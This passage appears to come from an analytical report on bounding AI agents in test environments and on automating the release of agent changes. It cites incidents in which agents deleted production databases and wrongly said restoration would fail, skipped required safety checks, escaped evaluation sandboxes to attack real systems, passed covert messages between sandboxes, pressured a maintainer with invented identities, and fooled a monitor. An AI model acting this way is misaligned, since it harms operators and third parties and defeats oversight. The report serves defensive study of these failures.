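The agent could reach production data because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr admits it never thought to check. "Development" accurately described Lemkin's work, but the agent was connected to the production database.

The harm was modest. The app was a demonstration, although some of its data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent had told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but the restoration succeeded. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically, and its documentation now says that each published app gets its own production database, which Replit creates when the user publishes. An agent connected only to the development database can't repeat the deletion, even if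 it ignores every warning.

The names of environments can also lead engineers to put weak limits in the wrong place. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* describes three settings for the agent's network access. The default is unrestricted internet access, which Microsoft recommends for short-term development or test environments without sensitive data. For production, it recommends sending the agent's traffic through the customer's own network and firewalls.

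That advice makes sense if the aim is to stop data leaking, since a test system with invented passengers has little to leak. Under the exception, however, an airline that followed it would give its least supervised agent an open connection to the internet. A person approves the agent's changes in production but not in the test system, so the test system needs stricter technical limits than production does.

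*Containing the Autonomous Operator* also sets permissions according to what an environment is called. Under Replit's old arrangement, its scheme would have let the agent alter live records freely, because the work counted as development. But the scheme requires a person to approve deletions even in development, which would have given someone a chance to stop the worst action. That rule is a sensible precaution against mislabeled environments and the loss of a colleague's unfinished work.

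Sorting by type of action has its own weakness, because an agent can often get the same effect in another way. Instead of deleting a service, for example, it can take the service offline by reducing the number of running copies to zero. The paper's sample rules forbid this too. The cluster's own control software enforces them, so they still apply if the agent gets around the gateway that normally checks its requests. The rest of the design adds limits that the names leave out, such as sandboxes with no stored credentials and normally no internet access. The design remains a proposal, and the paper reports no measurements of how well it works.

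### A year of running Microsoft's agent

Microsoft published an account in August 2026 of what it had learned from a year of running Azure SRE Agent. Four of the agent's mistakes, none of which involved an attacker, led its engineers to redesign the system:

- The agent's temporary login to a code repository expired during a test. It prompted a researcher to complete a new login, then stored the resulting credentials for later use.
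- Someone asked it to interpret a screenshot, and it had no tool for reading images. It sent the picture, which was only a test image, to a free service on the public internet.
- It came across a credential in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- It had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway, because it remembered a similar case in which this had been safe.

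The boundary failed in the first three cases, through a helpful person, an open network and a memory that outlasted the task. The fourth was a bad decision by an agent that had permission to shut down virtual machines and did so at the wrong moment. No sandbox would have prevented that without also preventing the legitimate shutdowns, though a boundary can limit the damage from a bad decision.

In the redesigned system, the code that the agent writes runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from the program that sets its permissions. Outgoing traffic fails unless Microsoft has allowed it. When a tool needs to log in, it gets a placeholder that works once, for one operation at one destination, and a proxy outside the machine substitutes the real credential. In production, Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions.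 The engineers want to replace some of those approvals with an independent guard that would let low-risk changes through, but they call this the least settled part of the design.

They also kept finding gaps. An action they had blocked in one tool was still possible through another. An outside tool server could expand what it offered without notice after Microsoft had accepted it. Both examples suggest that a boundary can fail without anyone deciding to weaken it.

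Microsoft doesn't report how many tasks the agent completed without trouble, so its account can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. The account is more convincing as a list of things that can go wrong, since Microsoft wants customers to give this product more freedom and had little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes. Microsoft also claims that outgoing traffic is blocked by default, but the product's documentation lists unrestricted access as the default. The two may describe different versions. Even the strictest setting in the documentation has exceptions. Connections to some outside services still use the public internet, and an administrator can let traffic to software registries and code repositories use it too. Anyone relying on that setting would have to check which exceptions were switched on.

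### Test environments that reached the outside world

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had reached real computer systems from test environments. Most cases arose in hacking exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The testers had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six, making up three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model obtained access to a database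 with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, which shows that an agent's code can affect machines the agent can't reach directly.

According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models also attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment, after receiving the same false assurance about internet access. None of these models had to break out, because the people running the tests had assumed a boundary that did not exist.

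Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, dating from January, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An organisation that discovers an open boundary may therefore need to do a lot of work to learn what went through it.

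Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. After a closer study it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated repeat of one incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Nobody can be sure how well these simulated rates carry over to real systems, but they are far too high to treat the newer models' improved behaviour as a boundary.

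The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

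No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its other systems. The sandbox protected AISI well enough, but it did not protect the maintainer, because AISI had built it to separate the agents from its own network, not from the public. So it makes little sense to call an environment bounded without saying who and what the boundary is meant to protect.

OpenAI's sandboxes had working restrictions, but agents still broke through the boundary. DW reported that OpenAI's first announcement of the breach described a "tightly controlled digital testing ground". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what the restrictions left out. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. During training runs in May and June, agents exploited weaknesses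 in the service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

OpenAI rebuilt the service in July after the agents' activity disabled it. Agents working on a hacking exercise soon got through again and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

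OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody had known about. Human error also contributed to the failure. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent's unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp their significance.

This risk is probably small for a company, such as an airline, that edits prompts with a released model, and considerably larger for a laboratory whose agents train or test new models. An airline's maintenance agent has no instructions to break into anything, and a released model comes with safeguards that the testers had removed. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the hacking exercise, and found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The rate was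 also low for models instructed to attack, with six bad runs in 141,006. But OpenAI's agents first got online during training, before the hacking exercise began.

### How to test a boundary

Some of the failures would have been easy to find. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the open connection sooner. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to let the model look for a way out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The testers should instruct the model to stop and report if it finds one.

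For the airline, much of the work is routine. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from the test system, try every stored password on the live system, and write a marked record into the test database to check whether it appears in production. Running the simulated passengers at full load would show whether the live service slows down. These checks don't require judging how well the agent behaves.

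Overlapping safeguards need separate tests, or one may hide the failure of another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes disabling the outer controls in turn and confirming that the next one stops the action by itself. For a similar purpose, Microsoft now asks in design reviews whether the agent can get the same effect through another tool. OpenAI's new network controls should prevent a single compromised service from giving an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks, and OpenAI is automating simulated attacks to test these controls continuously.

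A successful test is evidence only about the configuration and agents tested, at the time of the test. OpenAI's sandbox passed its tests and failed later. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. An organisation should test again whenever it changes the environment or gives the agent a stronger model. That could become expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks, although simple checks like the airline's are easy to automate.

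The choice of tasks also matters, because an agent with no permitted way to succeed has more reason to test the boundary. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking exercise, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. A false claim about the boundary can lead a model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

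Monitoring is a useful second defence because it can limit the damage when a boundary fails, but an environment that is safe only when its monitoring works is not bounded. AISI's security team stopped its runs within about an hour of an alert, and OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But one kind of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

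### Four hard cases

**A staging copy with real customer data.** Suppose the airline copies its live bookings into staging to make tests realistic. No passenger depends on the copy, so the agent can change or delete its records without hurting anyone. But a leak of passport numbers from staging is as bad as one from production, and it can't be undone. Microsoft's agent kept a customer's credential for a benign purpose, and the credential still ended up in places where nobody would think to look.

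Blocking the internet does not fully solve this problem. If an outside company runs the model, the agent must send that company whatever data it is working on. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists this among the risks its design cannot remove. The simplest remedy is to replace the real details with invented ones. If the airline cannot do that, it should treat the environment as bounded for changes but not for reading, and require approval before the agent gets access to the data.

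One company has already lost its database, at least temporarily, because its test account shared credentials with the live system. In April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a software company, when it ran into mismatched credentials. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an unrelated access token that worked across the whole account and used it to delete the production database in nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

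In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway offered tokens that worked in only one environment, but its design made it easy to create a token with far more access than the task needed. Railway recovered the data and now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

PocketOS's staging environment was not bounded, even though the agent's task had nothing to do with production. An agent has access to any credential it can read on the machine, even if nobody gave it that credential. The airline should also look for less obvious accounts that its test system shares with production. If the test system sends messages through the live messaging account, an invented cancellation could reach a real passenger's phone.

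A research cluster with a valuable training run surely counts as production, even though it may serve no users, because production includes systems that control real resources. A failed run can waste weeks of work on very expensive machines. After the July breach, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The delay was a precaution, not because agents had destroyed anything, but it shows that a breach in a research environment can disrupt a laboratory's main work.

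Saved copies of the model reduce the loss when a training run is damaged. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, after signs that the model was learning to fool its training process, and resumed from an earlier copy. If an agent damaged a run, the laboratory could lose only the work since the last good copy, as long as the agent could not reach the copies too. PocketOS's backups were no help in staging because the agent could reach them. An agent could have a bounded environment on the same cluster as the main run, but only if it had its own quota of machines and no access to the main run, that run's saved copies or the controls that assign machines to jobs.

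**A shadow run whose output staff read.** In a shadow run, the airline sends copies of live conversations to the altered customer-service agent and compares its answers with the current agent's. Passengers never see the new answers, and the altered agent's cancellation tool does nothing. By the technical measures, this environment can be well bounded, except that it contains real customer data.

But an employee who reads the results of the shadow run might cancel forty bookings that the altered agent marked as fraudulent. The run would then have affected forty passengers without any connection to the booking system. Technical limits cannot prevent this, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* concedes that an agent inside all the paper's defences can still write a misleading summary that somebody believes. People can be a good last defence, like the maintainer who refused the malicious code,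 but they can also easily help an agent across the boundary, like the researcher who completed a login for Microsoft's agent.

The airline can reduce the risk by showing staff overall comparisons instead of recommendations about named passengers, and by labelling the results as coming from an untested agent. It should also require anyone who wants to act on a particular result to check the booking in the live system and follow the usual cancellation procedure.

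## Undoing and checking a change: two preconditions that can be measured

A sandbox protects the airline's passengers only until a change leaves it. Someone then has to decide whether the maintenance agent's new prompt line is good enough to release, and remove it if that decision was wrong. Wang and Qi argue that software can do both jobs without a person, provided the organisation has kept the old version and has measured how accurate its verifier is (the test, program or model used to decide whether a change is good enough to adopt). Their October 2026 paper defines these two preconditions, describes a platform that enforces them and tests some of the assumptions behind them.

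The paper concerns the live reading of the exception because it covers automated loops that change agents in production, like the weekly prompt search that Wang and colleagues built at LinkedIn. Both measurements also matter in a sandbox, where recoverability determines how much of the company's own work an agent can wreck, and verifier strength determines how much an employee can rely on the test results when deciding on release.

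### Putting the old version back

Recoverability is how cheaply and completely an organisation can undo a bad change. Wang and Qi measure it in three ways:

- Re-approval, *g*, records whether the undo needs a new verdict from a verifier. If the airline saved its old prompt, it can simply write it back, and *g* = 0. If it trained a model further and kept no copy of the earlier weights, it has to produce a new change that reverses the old one, and the verifier that let the mistake through has to judge that as well. Then *g* = 1.
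- Restoration fidelity, *ρ*, is the share of a fixed set of tasks that come out the same after the undo as they did before the change.
- Blast radius, *β*, is the share of tasks that came out differently while the change was in place.

Agents don't give the same result every time, so Wang and Qi first compared runs of the unchanged agent. On 20 airline tasks from τ²-Bench, 95 per cent of outcomes matched. After they changed the prompt and then restored the saved copy, 95 per cent matched again. This was to be expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the original.

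They then hid the old prompt and had their system write an undo from scratch. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75, 83 and 90 per cent of 30 other tasks, and the verifier rejected all three. The unchanged agent matched itself on those tasks 98 per cent of the time. The attempts were close rewrites of one another, so they amount to little more than one test. A saved prompt takes up almost no space, though, so there is no good reason to depend on a reconstruction.

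Undoing a change doesn't reverse what the agent did while the change was in place. Wang and Qi installed three approved edits, one at a time, and ran each on 50 tasks. The edits altered the outcomes of 24, 28 and 24 per cent of the tasks, compared with 8 per cent when nothing had changed, an average difference of about 17 percentage points. The average success rate barely moved, because 18 tasks went from failure to success and 20 went the other way. An airline that watched only its average would have missed that some passengers were getting worse service. The 17-point figure, the blast radius, overstates the damage because it counts improvements as well as harm. But it also leaves out effects that the test tasks don't cover, such as a refund that the agent has already paid.

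A saved copy is not always enough for a full restoration. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by how reversible they are and sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the altered state. Under the third requirement, the airline cannot exactly undo a released prompt once a passenger has talked to the altered agent. It can do so in a test system with invented passengers, which is a good reason to treat testing and production differently.

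Restoring a copy can also destroy other people's work. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests where somebody edited a file after the agent had, writing back the saved file erased the later edit. Removing only the agent's edit kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, this method made no change. At the airline, if a colleague added a line about baggage fees on Tuesday and the platform restored Monday's prompt on Wednesday, the baggage line would be lost, but the undo would still count as easy under Wang and Qi's measure.

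People can also disagree about what is reversible. When one of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of its draft ratings with help from an AI, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved towards "harder to undo".

*DART* (2026) similarly distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is still valid, given what has happened since. For instance, if other programs had come to rely on the new version of the airline's cancellation tool, restoring the old one could break them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

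### How well a verifier judges

Verifier strength, *σ*, is how well a verifier's verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference on the same conversations. Wang and Qi measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the reference's.

One test used a language model to judge 80 simulated airline conversations. The reference verdicts came almost entirely from τ²-Bench's database check. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that this check passes a conversation only if the records end up exactly as they should.

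| | Reference passed | Reference failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Judge failed | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Total | 38 | 42 | 80 |

To get the correlation, multiply the two counts of correct verdicts, subtract the product of the two counts of errors, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

*σ* = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 1,108 / 1,580 ≈ 0.70

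The judge agreed with the reference on 68 of the 80 conversations, or 85 per cent, which is easier to understand than a correlation. But simple agreement can be misleading. If 90 of 100 conversations are good, a verifier that approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time without having examined anything. Its strength is 0. (Strictly, the formula then gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

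The figure of 0.70 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 1.00. The 80 conversations came from only 20 tasks, each run four times. All four false admits came from one task and all eight false rejects from two others, so the judge was wrong on every run of three tasks and right on every run of the other 17. Running the same tasks more often would not have averaged these errors away.

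Two verifiers of similar strength can also differ in which mistakes they make more often. The model judge passed 10 per cent of the bad conversations and failed 21 per cent of the good ones. A simpler program, which checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, scored 0.67 but passed 21 per cent of the bad conversations and failed 12 per cent of the good ones. Only false admits, the bad conversations that a verifier passes, can let a harmful change through, so Wang and Qi suggest a separate limit on them where they would do serious harm. Showing that a judge passes no more than 5 per cent of bad conversations would take about 59 different tasks that the reference fails, with the judge passing none of them.

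A high strength also means little if the reference can miss the fault in question, as with the airline's cancellation problem. If a passenger wants to cancel, the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asked first. The database check would catch the fault only when the agent cancelled a booking the passenger wanted to keep. A verifier could therefore agree perfectly with this reference and still not show whether the new prompt line works.

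The reference can also be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), people and language models reviewed failures on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, to find those caused by the benchmark rather than the agent. Real customer service may have no complete reference. *CARE* (2026), a system for replacing the model behind a live customer-service agent, is based on the premise that no verifier can certify a whole conversation as correct. Wang and Qi would accept a fixed set of labelled conversations as a reference, so the airline could have employees read a few hundred and mark whether the agent asked before cancelling. This takes human work, but the airline can reuse the labels each time it measures a verifier.

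### A judge that always gave the same score

Wang and Qi's best argument for measuring verifiers comes from their own platform. Before the platform trains a model further, it collects past conversations into a training set, and a small language model scores the set's variety from 0 to 1. The platform doesn't train on a set that scores too low. The scoring model was instructed to lower the score if a few tasks supplied most of the examples.

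Wang and Qi gave the judge sets built from three tasks, in which the most common task supplied from a third to about five-sixths of the examples. The judge returned 0.250 all 40 times, and gave the same score when they deleted every mention of balance from its prompt. The company had assumed that the check worked because it always returned a score.

They tried 37 combinations of judge, wording and data, and in nine of them the score never changed with the balance. All nine failures came from the same small model, which was used in 33 of the combinations. Two larger models did respond to the balance when they received identical inputs. Because they were exploring one fault in one check, mostly with one model, nine in 37 is not a failure rate for model judges in general.

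Evaluators can find this fault by deleting the property that a judge is supposed to assess and checking whether its score changes. This took Wang and Qi only 40 calls to the model. They also recommend checking that the settings a judge depends on have taken effect, because their company's gateway had been dropping the required output format without reporting an error. They fixed the judge with clearer wording. When told to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old instructions. Explicit limits similarly improved the automated reviewers of agents' actions.

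The same judge could work with one set of inputs and fail with another, so a measurement of its strength applies only to the set-up that was tested. If the airline changes the judge's model or instructions, Wang and Qi would treat its strength as unknown until the airline measures it again.

### What the rule permits

Under the rule, a change may go live without a person's approval only if *g* = 0 and *σ* ≥ *σ*min, where *σ*min is a minimum the organisation has set in advance. If either quantity is unmeasured, the platform refuses the change, records what was missing and leaves the decision to a person. Wang and Qi distinguish this refusal from a rejection, which means the verifier found the change to be worse.

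The airline's prompt fix meets the first condition as long as the airline has kept the old prompt. If the airline used the model judge and set a minimum of 0.6, the measured 0.70 would be enough, and the new line would go live before anyone read it. But the true strength could easily be below 0.6, so a careful airline would compare its minimum with the lower end of the interval, 0.36, and the edit would wait for a person to approve it.

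A fine-tune with no saved copy of the earlier weights doesn't qualify for the exception, however good the verifier is, because even a strong verifier makes some mistakes and these would be permanent. An easy undo doesn't make up for a weak verifier either, since the platform would only replace one unproven version with another. Wang and Qi's platform keeps the previous weights but still leaves weight updates to a person, because it has no verifier of known strength for them.

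The rule sets no minimum performance for the person who takes over, although a language model that blocked as few dangerous commands as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment would not qualify as a verifier. An organisation that already measures its software could also measure how well its reviewers perform.

Wang and Qi also tried, but failed, to show that a weaker verifier picks worse changes. They used the reference to choose the best of eight versions of the airline agent's prompt, then weakened it by flipping a growing share of its verdicts at random. As the verifier's strength fell from 1 to 0, the average loss from picking the wrong prompt rose from 0 to 6.7 percentage points. This trend could easily be chance (one-sided *p* = 0.23), and they found no trend when they repeated the test with retail tasks.

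The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Wang and Qi estimate that they needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20, and even choosing a prompt at random would have lost only 6.9 points on average. The loss of only 0.3 points at a verifier strength of 0.6 is also little reassurance about mediocre verifiers, because random errors tend to cancel out over many conversations and the real judge's errors did not. It kept failing on the same three tasks, so a prompt edit that affected those tasks could mislead it however many conversations it read.

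A verifier with a strength of 0 is clearly useless, but nobody yet knows how much better 0.9 is than 0.6, so nobody can name a minimum that would suit every organisation. Wang and Qi propose that each organisation decide how large a loss it can tolerate, measure the loss at different strengths on a varied set of candidate changes, and choose the lowest strength at which the loss is reliably small enough. This method can't set a minimum if the candidates are too alike to show any difference between strengths, as Wang and Qi's were.

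The rule covers only cases where a verifier mistakenly approves a change, and Wang and Qi explicitly exclude adversarial or misaligned agents. An agent that was trying to fool the verifier, or could alter its own tests, might get a harmful change approved even if the verifier's measured strength was high. Wang and Qi also tested only prompt edits, on a benchmark, and applied the rule to their platform after the fact. Their conclusions about tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions alone.

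Both authors work at Uniphore, which sells a platform for deploying, fine-tuning and continuously optimising agents. Uniphore would benefit commercially from a rule that lets such a platform install most of its own changes, though they did publish the failure of their own judge and a null result on one of their main assumptions. Others who automate the same work still have people control releases. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, a change advances only if it improves the cases it was meant to fix and leaves a set of control cases stable, and human reviewers still decide what reaches production.

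### Why reused tests make changes look better

In the experiment with eight prompts, the unweakened reference picked a version that scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to choose it than on new tasks. Wang and Qi attribute about half of this gap to the new tasks being harder and the rest to selection, though there were too few tasks for either part to be statistically clear.

Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose the maintenance agent tries 20 edits that do nothing, testing each on 100 conversations, and the agent it maintains has a true success rate of 50%. Luck will typically move each score about five points up or down. On average, the best-scoring edit will look about nine points better than it is, and the airline would keep that edit.

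The problem gets worse when earlier results influence what the agent tries next, because its proposals gradually adapt to the quirks of one test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes unrelated to it, and set half aside for checking. An imaginary analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined them to make predictions. These appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate, even on the half set aside, although no method could truly do better than 50 per cent.

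The same thing happens to agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a stress test in which an agent revised its own memory and its method of finding evidence, with the same 20 questions used to suggest and to judge each change. After ten rounds, its score on those questions had risen by 24.4 points, but its score on new questions had fallen by 2.2 points. One change had stored a question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer. The agent then got that question right, but the stored entry also came up whenever a new question contained the word "album", and it led the agent to discard evidence it needed.

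According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), most self-improving agents keep any change that raises the test score. With small language models and no real improvement available, this rule led to 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run. PACE replaces it with a kind of bet. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and only tasks that exactly one of them solves count. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins, and shrinks by half each time it loses. The agent adopts the change once the stake reaches 20, for instance after eight wins in a row. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent.

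That limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes may still adopt about five. Stricter methods limit the risk over the whole run, but they can block nearly every change. Gao and colleagues tried two versions of the method in *SGM* (2025), which divides a fixed risk budget among all the changes an agent attempts. With at most 40 test questions per change, one version accepted no changes and the other accepted three in the entire experiment.

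Their own method, which limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, did better. On average, 2.8 per cent of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.6 per cent under the usual habit. Yet the agents' final gains were similar, averaging about 25 and 24 points. The agents had started with planted weaknesses, so both methods could make large early gains, and the usual one only caused some temporary losses. Those losses would matter little in a sandbox, but on a live system they would affect passengers.

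### Fixing the terms before the audit

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The agent may experiment freely on development data, but it must then freeze its candidate before a separate auditor draws fresh test cases. By then, the organisation has fixed what to measure, how large an improvement would be worth having and how much deterioration it would tolerate elsewhere. If the agent revises the candidate after seeing the audit results, the revised version needs new test cases.

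A candidate passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- On at least one main objective, it beats the current version by at least a set margin, *δ*.
- On every protected ability, it falls short of a fixed reference version by no more than a set tolerance, *ε*.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools and data it may use.

At the airline, the main objective could be the share of cancellations that the agent confirms first, and the protected abilities could include rebooking passengers and answering questions about fees. A large gain in confirmations could not make up for worse rebooking.

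The reference version stays the same when the airline adopts a new prompt. If each prompt only had to come within two points of the previous one, ten edits could lose 20 points in total without any of them failing. With a fixed reference, the loss can never exceed two points. The airline can replace the reference, but it has to test the new one against the old, and any loss it accepts in that test counts towards the total.

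To be safe, the auditor compares the margins with a pessimistic estimate of the gain and not with the gain itself:

*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − [*w* + √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*)]

Here *d* is the average gain the verifier measures on *n* fresh cases. The verifier's average overstatement of the gain, *w*, is measured on *m* other cases that a trusted reference also scored. The square roots allow for sampling error in the two averages, and *e* and *c* are the accepted risks that these allowances are too small. Suppose the verifier measures a gain of 14 points and overstates it by 3, and each allowance is 2.5 points. Then *L* = 14 − 2.5 − (3 + 2.5) = 6, which exceeds the required margin of 5. If the verifier overstated the gain by 5 points, *L* would be 4 and the airline would keep its old prompt, although the new one might well be better.

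Wang and Qi measure a verifier once for each set-up, whereas Lonkar measures it again for every candidate because a change can affect the verifier as well as the agent. For example, a prompt that makes the agent sound more careful may sway a model judge without making the agent more careful.

Each new candidate receives a smaller share of the accepted risk, so the chance of ever passing a bad one stays below a set total, such as 5 per cent, however many the agent proposes. With three measures and a true gain 10 points above the margin, the first candidate needs 16,913 fresh cases and 67,651 calibration cases per measure under Lonkar's planning formula, and the hundredth needs nearly three times as many. These numbers are conservative, and better statistical methods could reduce them. But if the trusted reference is a group of employees, they would have to compare tens of thousands of pairs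 of conversations before the airline could add one line to a prompt without human review.

Lonkar has tested the procedure only in simulations. When the simulated verifier overstated gains by 25 points, a rule that did not account for the overstatement accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while Lonkar's rule accepted none. But with only 5,000 cases in each sample, Lonkar's rule also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good changes.

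A candidate that passes the audit first runs on a small, monitored share of live traffic, with stopping conditions set in advance, and becomes permanent only if it does well there. Lonkar allows low-impact changes to go through this whole process without human approval, but would keep human review for high-impact changes and for verifiers whose reliability is uncertain.

An audit can take much less work in a sandbox, because simulated passengers can supply thousands of conversations overnight and a program can check the bookings. But the guarantee then covers only passengers like the simulated ones. In another of Lonkar's simulations, the calibration cases were unlike the audit cases, so the verifier seemed to overstate gains by 5 points when it actually overstated them by 25. The procedure accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 runs.

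## The argument for the exception, premise by premise

The case for letting an agent work in a sandbox without approval has four premises:

1. Actions inside the environment cannot do serious harm outside it.
2. Having a person approve each of those actions prevents little harm.
3. Approval has costs, including attention taken from decisions that matter more.
4. Nothing reaches production without a separate decision by an accountable person.

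If all four premises are true, the airline loses almost nothing by letting its maintenance agent rewrite and test prompts without approval. Premise 1 limits the damage from a mistake in the sandbox. Premises 2 and 3 compare the problems approval prevents with the burden it imposes, and premise 4 keeps a person between the agent's work and the passengers.

### Harm outside the sandbox

The main reason to believe premise 1 is that technical limits hold whether or not the agent behaves well, and engineers can test them. But agents have reached real systems from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic believed were closed. Nobody can show that a boundary has no unknown weakness, so "cannot" should be weakened to a claim that serious harm outside the boundary is very unlikely.

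A defender of the exception can reply that a leaky boundary is a reason to repair the boundary or keep the agent out of that environment. It is a reason to require human approval only if the approver would have stopped the agent, which is doubtful. A tester who believes the environment has no internet access will probably approve an attack on a server that looks simulated.

Human approval slows the agent down. Someone who has to read each command might get through a few hundred a day, whereas an unattended agent can try thousands overnight and so has more chances to find a hole in the sandbox. A person at the keyboard may also notice something odd and stop the run. Without one, many organisations don't know how long stopping it would take. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, polled its field in 2026 and found that 56 per cent of respondents did not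 know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, while 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour (*RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, 2026). The question covered AI systems in general, and a small sandbox may be easier to shut down.

### What approval prevents

One reason to accept premise 2 is that mistakes in a sandbox do little harm. If the maintenance agent ruins its copy of the prompt, the airline restores the saved version and loses a few minutes. Another reason is that reviewers rarely stop dangerous actions anyway, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests.

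However, if reviewers' carelessness were enough to justify dropping approval in the sandbox, it would also justify dropping it for live bookings. Anyone who wants to keep approval in production therefore has to defend premise 2 mainly on the grounds that little is at stake in the sandbox.

Sometimes a lot is at stake outside production. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A defender of the exception can answer that this environment was not bounded, since the agent could reach work it was not supposed to delete. The defender can add that auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked the commands, and that an organisation can still run such a reviewer in a sandbox where it drops human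 approval.

### Violations that no single action shows

Approving actions one at a time has another weakness, which better reviewers would not fix. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that the violations organisations worry about often lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and emailing an outside address are each harmless alone, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Two agents can also break a rule together while each stays within its own permissions. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal delegates a task to a trading agent, deal information and trading information may end up in one place.

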